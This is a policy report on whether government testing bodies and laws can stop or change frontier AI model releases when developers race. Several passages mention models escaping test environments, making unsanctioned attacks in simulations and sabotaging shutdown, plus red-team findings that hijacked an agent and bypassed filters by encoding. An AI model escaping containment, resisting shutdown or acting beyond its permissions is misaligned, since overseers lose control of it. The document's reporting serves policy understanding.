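# Can governance and government testing bind the release of frontier AI models when developers race?

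## What it means for a test result to bind a release

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. They write text and software, and increasingly carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some of the models' valuable abilities are also dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Governments have therefore begun to test the models before public release. Britain founded its testing institute in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries.

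In most places, the government and the company learn from the tests, and the company decides for itself whether to release the model. Lawmakers, developers and researchers disagree over whether a test result can change that decision when rival companies are only weeks behind.

### How a release comes about

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's parameters, on servers the developer controls. Employees can immediately start using the model to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment. The developer alone decides whether to do this, and it can go on for weeks before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced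 models, but it does not have to wait for a reply.

Company staff then test what the model can do, such as how well it breaks into computer networks or how much it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Most frontier developers have published a company safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds (defined levels of dangerous capability) and the safeguards for each level. The company writes the policy, runs the tests and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.

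Outside evaluators from governments and private testing firms usually get access around the same time, for pre-deployment evaluation. Developers often give government testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This shows what the model can do once someone has defeated its protections. In the United States and Britain, the developer chooses which evaluators to admit and for how long. Private evaluators are in the weakest position because a developer can restrict their access or drop them altogether, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). European law takes away part of this choice. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that makers of very capable models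 have a legal duty to use external experts, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Engineers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a released model from doing harm. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who want the riskier functions. Evaluators attack these safeguards and report vulnerabilities to the company, which fixes them but still decides when the fixes are good enough. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

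Executives then decide whether to release the model, when, and to whom. Companies often release a model to a chosen group of customers first, then widen access if they see no trouble. While the model stays on the company's own servers, the company can narrow access again or switch the model off. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. American government testers have assessed it, and they can use their assessment to warn users but not to undo the release.

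### Three government bodies

The US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. By October 2026, the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it cannot stop a release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which cover guidelines, voluntary agreements and evaluations, and gives it no power over what companies do with the results.

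Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ruled out a regulatory role, responsibility for release decisions, and any attempt to certify a system as "safe". The institute cannot stop a release and has no legal power to demand a model for testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that it depends on developers' goodwill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham kept to this voluntary approach at the turn of December 2026, when he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

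The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to a model, require safeguards, and make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission lists these powers in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office can therefore take a model off the European market, but the Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing one.

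The Office has so far used the mildest of these powers, the request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told the reporters in Lisbon that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations can follow.

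### When a finding binds

A test result is binding if it stops or changes a release the developer would otherwise have made. If the developer would have released the same model on the same date and terms without the result, the result was not binding, however alarming it was. A two-week delay, an extra filter or a shorter list of customers counts as a change.

Anthropic's model Mythos shows why the comparison is necessary. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI had access for testing and published its findings six days after the announcement. A government test and a withheld model therefore coincided, but Anthropic's stated reason was its own fear, and it had announced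 its decision before the institute published anything. The institute may have shared results privately beforehand, but nothing in the public sequence of events suggests that they led Anthropic to withhold the model.

A company can also learn something new from an evaluator and act on it. Suppose an institute discovers a way round a filter, the company agrees that the flaw is serious, and its engineers spend a week fixing it. Without the finding, the company would have released the model a week earlier with the flaw, so the public is probably safer. But the delay depended on the executives' own judgement of the evidence, because they could have read the same report, thought it overblown and kept to the original date.

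Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the finding is therefore necessary but not enough. We also need to ask what would happen if the company rejected the finding. If the release would still go ahead unchanged, the finding has persuaded the company without binding it.

This distinction matters because evaluators and developers can easily agree when a fix takes a week and no rival is close, but the same company may read the evidence differently when a finding calls for a three-month delay and a competitor is about to launch. A long record of companies fixing what evaluators found is good evidence that testing improves safeguards, but weak evidence that a company would hold back a release if the next finding required a much longer delay.

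This definition is hard to apply to real cases because nobody observes a release that did not happen. Outsiders have to work from announced dates, leaks and published company documents. A rule can also change releases before any evaluator has found anything, since a developer that expects an authority to object may add safeguards in advance or never propose the release. Counting the launches that findings stopped would miss that effect.

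### Five grades of force

Findings differ in what happens to a developer that ignores them. In rough order of strength:

1. Advice. The evaluator tells the developer what it found, and the developer does as it likes. CAISI's agreements work this way: NIST describes their purpose as, among other things, "driving voluntary product improvements".
2. Public embarrassment. The evaluator publishes, and the developer may lose standing with customers, investors and legislators. On 28 September 2026, when OpenAI had already begun to release GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the model made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks by way of software that the victim relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.
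3. Contract. The developer has promised someone to respect the result, and that party can sue or walk away. A bank, for instance, could buy access to a model on the written term that the developer will supply no new version until an outside evaluator has cleared it.
4. Condition on access. Whoever controls something the developer wants, such as a market or a government's custom, opens it only on terms that follow from the finding. The EU AI Office can require a provider to reduce a risk it has identified if the model is to stay on sale in Europe.
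5. Legal prohibition. The release is unlawful unless the developer satisfies the authority. A US bill of 10 November 2026, the American AI Security Act, would generally make deployment depend on the developer's carrying out the recommendations of the National Security Agency, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

A company can ignore advice it disagrees with. Embarrassment puts some pressure on a company, but how much depends on whether customers care and whether the finding becomes public before the launch. The other three can constrain a company against its will, at least in principle.

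The upper grades can weaken in practice. The European powers, for example, are backed by fines. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than 9 billion euros. A company that expected to lose more than the fine by waiting could still release its model and pay.

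The American bill has a different weakness. The agency would have 30 days for a review, with a possible extension of another 30, and the developer could deploy if the government did not finish in time. A slow review would therefore make the prohibition close to advisory. The bill still goes well beyond current US policy. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary government access of up to 30 days and states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

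### Race pressure

Race pressure is the loss a developer or a country expects if it waits and its rivals do not. For a company the loss is mostly commercial. Customers choose the most capable model available and build their products around it, and investors and skilled staff tend to follow. If a developer is six weeks ahead of its closest rival, a 30-day review uses up most of that lead and a 60-day review puts the developer behind, unless the rival must undergo the same review.

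Delaying a release also reduces risk less when competitors don't delay. If a competitor is going to release a model with the same dangerous ability next month, a developer that holds back prevents only one month of exposure and gives up its place in the market. Executives who worry about the danger can therefore conclude that delay is pointless and release anyway, even if each would prefer that everyone wait.

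Countries reason in a similar way, but about military and economic strength rather than market share. A government may fear that delaying its own companies will hand the lead to another state, which in Washington usually means China. This concern also appears in the task list of the testing body, CAISI, which includes assessing international competition, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and securing US dominance of international standards. The officials who might find a reason to hold back an American model are therefore also instructed to help keep American companies ahead. The list does not prove that they have softened any finding, but the Associated Press reports that some critics fear this could happen, now that CAISI officials have been asked to report informally to the White House.

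Race pressure depends on what a company expects its rivals to do. A company that wrongly believes a rival is about to launch is under as much pressure as one that is right, and a credible assurance that the rival will wait can relieve that pressure before anyone has slowed down.

Four groups disagree about what to do. The first thinks voluntary testing and the companies' own commitments are enough. The second wants the law to require approval before release. The third would leave the decision to the developer and rely on disclosure, audits and liability. The fourth thinks no country can bind releases alone. They differ on five questions of fact: whether competition makes companies break promises to delay release, whether governments have the power to stop a release, whether tests are good enough to justify withholding a model, whether evaluators can work as fast as companies release models,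 and whether public release is the right point to control.

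## The case for voluntary testing and company commitments

The first group wants governments to test frontier models with the developers' consent and leave release decisions to the companies. The Trump administration has built its policy on this view, and the British government takes a similar approach. Most large developers support this approach in practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the president's executive order on voluntary testing when he signed it in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Their support doesn't rule out legislation. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said at the time that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", and several developers signed an accord in September that acknowledges its terms might one day become law.

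The most detailed proposal comes from outside government. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) suggested a short voluntary testing period before developers release models with substantially new capabilities. Dean Ball is a former White House adviser on AI, and Kevin Frazier directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas.

### Why supporters prefer cooperation

Testing a frontier model well takes knowledge that neither the developer nor the government has alone. The developer knows how the model works and can switch off its refusals, while the government knows which weapons and methods of attack worry it most. In a blueprint for federal rules, OpenAI lists classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence among the assets that no private company can replicate. Supporters of voluntary testing expect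 engineers to share more with testers they regard as partners than with inspectors. A company under legal compulsion could hand over only what the statute requires and have lawyers vet every answer. This argument is plausible, but there is little evidence either way, because the EU AI Office gained the power to demand access to models only in August 2026.

Supporters also doubt that legislators can write rules that last. In *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, an interview with Tews (2026), Frazier said that the computing power used in training was once a fair guide to how dangerous a model might be, but that open models now come close to the frontier and it has become harder to tell risky models from safe ones. Congress would have to amend a statute built around a computing threshold, whereas CAISI can renegotiate an agreement. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has already renegotiated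 its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The same flexibility also lets an administration weaken an agreement quickly.

Companies have reasons not to release a dangerous model besides the promises in their safety frameworks. If criminals used one to shut down a hospital, customers might leave and legislators would demand controls. No law required Anthropic to withhold Mythos, but in June it still offered the model only to selected partners. However, Fortune reported that Anthropic had just added 150 organisations to the group.

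The White House also cites national strength. In late July Trump said he did not want to restrict companies so much that "all of a sudden we come in second to China", according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

### The "kick the tires" proposal

Ball and Frazier reviewed the statutes a president might use to compel testing and found no secure legal basis in any of them, so their proposal uses only powers that federal agencies already have.

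A developer would give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. CAISI would run published, objective tests on it, each tied to specific threats. If CAISI concluded that the model would expose public bodies or businesses to attack, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. CISA's director would then judge whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, CISA could draw on the existing Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help state and local governments and private firms find and fix their weaknesses.

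The testing period gives defenders time to prepare for a model that the developer will release anyway. Ball and Frazier worried that developers learn what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse. A CAISI finding under their plan would not bind the developer, but it could prevent much harm if defenders repaired their systems in time. Two or three weeks is very short notice for a small town with no security staff, though, and Ball and Frazier stress how poorly equipped such organisations are.

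Ball and Frazier expect developers to agree to voluntary testing out of self-interest. Suppose a company releases a model with strong hacking abilities days before the November elections. Politicians could claim that someone had used it to tamper with election systems, and the company would find the claim hard to dismiss. It would be in a better position if CAISI had tested the model and CISA had warned election officials. Ball and Frazier also argue that cooperation is the companies' best chance of avoiding a mandatory system. Companies would stop cooperating, however, if CISA didn't protect what they tell it.

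### Voluntary access in the United States and Britain

CAISI already has much of the access this plan requires. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. By that date CAISI had done 40-odd evaluations, including some of advanced unreleased models. Evaluators can work in classified environments, which presumably lets them use threat information that they could not take to a company's offices. Specialists from other agencies contribute through a task force that CAISI convenes.

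The public learns little from these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. NIST's May announcement does not report how many evaluations led a developer to change a model or move a launch. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*.

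UK AISI's voluntary access can also be extensive. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the institute versions of its models without some of their safeguards, along with unreleased prototypes of its safeguard systems. Outside testing can make a company's warning more credible. After Anthropic withheld Mythos, a decision some people dismissed as a publicity move, UK AISI found that the model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, which Ball and Frazier say would take humans 20 hours.

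### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the administration added a separate process for models with strong hacking abilities. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set it up.

Clause 3(a) directs the agencies to develop a classified set of tests, or benchmark, for advanced cyber capabilities and to choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model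 that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen would fall outside the process.

Clause 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The government must protect confidential information and intellectual property.
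- The developer and the government can together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period is a maximum, down from 90 days in a draft that the White House dropped in May. It ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch, so the government could see a model early. Frazier noted that the order leaves unclear whether these are calendar or business days. The bigger gap is that section 3 has no procedure for disagreement, so the order gives the NSA no next step if it thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the developer does not.

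Clause 3(c) rules out using section 3 to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. The Congressional Research Service identified three possible gaps in the voluntary design: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks.

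### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and presented it to companies on 4 August. An official who confirmed its completion would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with the discussions. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the government, while Meta and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, might not. The definition of a covered model was loose enough that a company and the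 White House could read it differently. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds because nobody can recall open-weight models after release.

On 9 September, 28 organisations ranging from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that national security might justify withholding some portions, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of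 early December 2026, the framework appears not to have been published.

### The White House Accord

The executive order deals with the government's access to models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, deals with how companies police themselves. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

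1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep the model from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
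4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor judges whether the company's controls work as intended, so a company could pass the audit and still release a model that government testers considered too dangerous. No layer requires the company to wait for the audit before releasing a model.

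The companies agreed the first deadlines with officials on 3 December 2026 (CNA, 2026). By 31 December they are to form the internal teams, hire the external auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. They are therefore due to hire the auditors a month before they are due to have the standards the auditors might be expected to audit against.

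The companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns, however, that regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

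### Flaws that developers fixed

Supporters can point to serious flaws that government testers found and companies repaired. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI reported that September that the testers had found two new security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack, which worked about half the time, let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

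UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to engineering changes. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a general way past its filters by encoding harmful exchanges, and that it had redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

Outside testers evidently find flaws that company staff miss, and direct contact with engineers can get them fixed quickly. But these accounts come from the companies, which could choose what to report. CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI had released it, so its findings could not have delayed the launch. Neither company reported postponing a launch because of a government finding.

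### From fixing flaws to accepting delay

Critics object that a company loses almost nothing by delaying a release one day for a repair but may lose its lead in a long delay. Supporters can reply that long delays will rarely be necessary, because a developer can often add filters, remove a risky function or limit access to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. They can also point to signs that companies will wait without a legal order. Ramkumar reported that OpenAI delayed its latest tools while the administration completed the framework, and that industry executives thought it risky to skip the review, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary frameworks with broad participation to become standards of care, the level of caution expected of a responsible company.

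OpenAI's delay is useful evidence because the company lost time in a competitive market. But OpenAI was waiting for the government to settle a process. It had not received an adverse finding it disagreed with, and it could expect the wait to be short.

Reputational pressure also works only if people know what happened. Ball and Frazier think companies will want to avoid the headline "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate", but a journalist can write that only after learning that the company bypassed the test. The benchmark is classified, the framework is unpublished and the testing body no longer publishes its research, so a company could reject a finding without the public hearing about it. Ball and Frazier's plan, with its published tests, would put more pressure on companies than the administration's system.

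Frazier told Tews that a future administration could praise companies that take part in testing and call out those that don't, with real consequences for their business. But pressure strong enough to make a company accept a costly delay would remove much of the freedom that voluntary testing is supposed to preserve. Some critics think the American system has already reached that point.

The case for voluntary testing is stronger when the alternative is a weak mandatory system. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but would not let CAISI block deployment and would let developers release their models if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that this requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Such a law might give CAISI access to companies that now refuse it, but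 it would do little to make a reluctant company accept a finding.

The case for voluntary testing therefore depends on developers being more afraid of causing a disaster than of losing their lead when a test finding calls for months of delay and a rival is about to launch.

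## The case for approval by law before release

Supporters of an approval requirement want a law that bars a developer from releasing a covered model until a public authority permits it. They argue that nobody should trust a company to act on a finding when doing so would mean losing its lead, because the executives who judge the evidence would also bear the loss. If the rule applied to every rival, a company would lose much less ground by waiting.

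A company six weeks ahead of its closest rival would lose that lead if it went through a 60-day review and the rival did not. If the law requires both to be reviewed for 60 days, the leader still launches six weeks ahead. Customers get both models later, but neither company gains on the other. Executives who would refuse a voluntary review for fear of losing their lead could reasonably support a compulsory one.

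However, the shared rule only makes developers wait equally for review. If the authority finds a serious fault in the leader's model and clears the rival's, the leader falls behind and has a strong incentive to dispute the finding. Compulsory testing alone would not be enough, so supporters also want the authority to have the power to refuse release.

### How the proposal developed

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues set out much of the reasoning in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, nobody can reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and some means of enforcing the standards. The means they considered included licensing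 and giving a supervisory authority the power to punish violations.

In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework for legislation that called for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) set the goal that developers should release frontier models only when the government can assure the public that the models are aligned and safe. A developer would have to demonstrate safety with extensive testing and analysis, much as an aircraft maker does before certification. The regulator could control training, the publication of a model's weights (its parameters) and customers' access through an online interface. Mark and Scher present approval as an example for legal analysis and do not rank it above other policies.

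Under voluntary testing, the government has to persuade a company that a model is too dangerous to release. An approval requirement shifts the burden of proof to the company, which has to persuade the government that the model is safe enough and cannot release it while the evidence is unclear.

The executive order of June 2026 disclaimed mandatory licensing, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that a mandatory system would need the order's benchmark.

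The administration's conduct since then has given supporters another argument. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to two Anthropic models. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. Because the rules are secret, a president could hold back one company's model and clear the model of a competitor in which his family had invested.

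The think tank asks Congress for a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This is weaker than an approval requirement, since developers could release a model unless the government acted. Its complaint still helps the case for approval by law, because if officials are going to decide on releases anyway, developers and the public would be better off with published criteria and a right of appeal.

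### The bills in Congress

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Several bills would give the government more power over frontier models, but most would not require approval before release.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill's text contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval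 framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it would keep a model off the market until it met such criteria.

The department would test the system and give the developer a formal report on its risks. A developer that had cooperated fully could then release the system however bad the report was. The bill leaves open whether a developer counts as having "participated" before the tests are complete, so an assertive energy secretary might try to hold a system back by prolonging the tests.

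The senators treat the programme as a first stage. Within 360 days the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on a Machine Intelligence Research Institute site, supports the bill because it would lay an institutional foundation for later governance. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, and AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, still listed it as a proposal in February 2026.

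Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a private organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to assess them. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because the organisation would assess the company's whole approach to risk, a new model could go on sale between reports.

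The company would have 14 days to say how it would respond to any recommended fixes. It could face fines for refusing access or failing to reply, but the bill sets no separate penalty for rejecting a recommendation. Large developers would also have to register before developing or releasing a frontier model. Registration would require them to pay a fee and file names, addresses, owners and contacts, but would not involve an official review of the model.

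The bill would give the Commerce Secretary power to stop a release. A licensed organisation that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods. Each day of violation could cost $10 million, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. A finding backed by a suspension order would bind the developer. But the secretary would have to act and then defend the order with evidence, whereas under an approval requirement the model would stay unreleased until the developer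 had made its case.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower. Companies would have to be able to shut their systems down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or causing at least ten deaths. The incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so the secretary could not act solely because government testers saw a model sabotage its own shutdown in a laboratory. The bill does not provide for any test before release.

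The American AI Security Act of November 2026 comes closest to an approval requirement, but a developer could still release its model if the National Security Agency missed its deadline.

These bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hopes to pass a bill before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). He may mean a bill other than the FRONTIER Act, because the one the newspaper describes includes funding for CAISI, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

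Democrats won both chambers in November. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her 19 November outline would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she has not released the full text. The other changes reported so far concern incident reports, disclosure and audits, and none would require approval before release.

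### Europe: notification with a power to intervene

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

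A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time they put it on the market. The report describes the model, the company's evaluations and safeguards, and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. In some circumstances the full report can follow up to 15 working days after the launch. The Office may therefore receive the evidence on the day Europeans start using the model, or later.

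The Commission can fine providers, take models off the market, and evaluate models itself or through independent experts it appoints. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk.

Under this system, developers notify the Office, which has the power to intervene. If the Office does nothing, the release goes ahead lawfully, whereas an approval requirement would keep the model off the market until the Office approved it. By early December 2026 the Office was not known to have done more than request information, so it is still unclear whether it would order a company to withdraw a frontier model.

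### China: approval that mainly tests content

China already comes close to requiring approval for public AI services. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Formally, the provider only has to file, but in practice it waits for the authorities to accept the filing before opening the service to the public.

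The assessment mostly covers the service's output. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of others' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse. A model could pass these tests and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

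The requirement has probably delayed some launches. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the first group of companies received clearance. The measures had taken effect two weeks earlier, so much of the five-month wait may have come from uncertainty about rules that the government was still writing.

China's experience suggests that a state can hold back commercially important AI services even while trying to catch up with a rival. But it is little evidence of whether officials can judge dangerous capabilities. The measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can use a model internally without the assessment.

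### Legal obstacles in the United States

Mark and Scher think that an American approval law could survive in court if Congress drafted it carefully. The least settled question is whether it would violate free speech protections. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to export his encryption software, and a federal district court treated the software as speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but probably not its weights, which no person reads as a message. Bernstein's case set no binding precedent, so a court could decide otherwise.

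If a court did treat the release of a model as speech, an approval requirement would be a prior restraint, which forbids speech before it happens. To justify the classic form of prior restraint, such as a ban on publishing research, the government has to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply a more lenient standard to model approval, treating it as administrative licensing with safeguards for the applicant.

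The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof. Supporters favor approval partly because it would let the government keep a model off the market simply by remaining unconvinced, and a law that met these conditions would remove that power. If model weights are not speech, Congress could leave the burden of proof with the developer.

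Approval would also need clear authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to have such authority in statute before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation. Similarly, Ball and Frazier find that existing statutes offer no secure basis even for compulsory testing.

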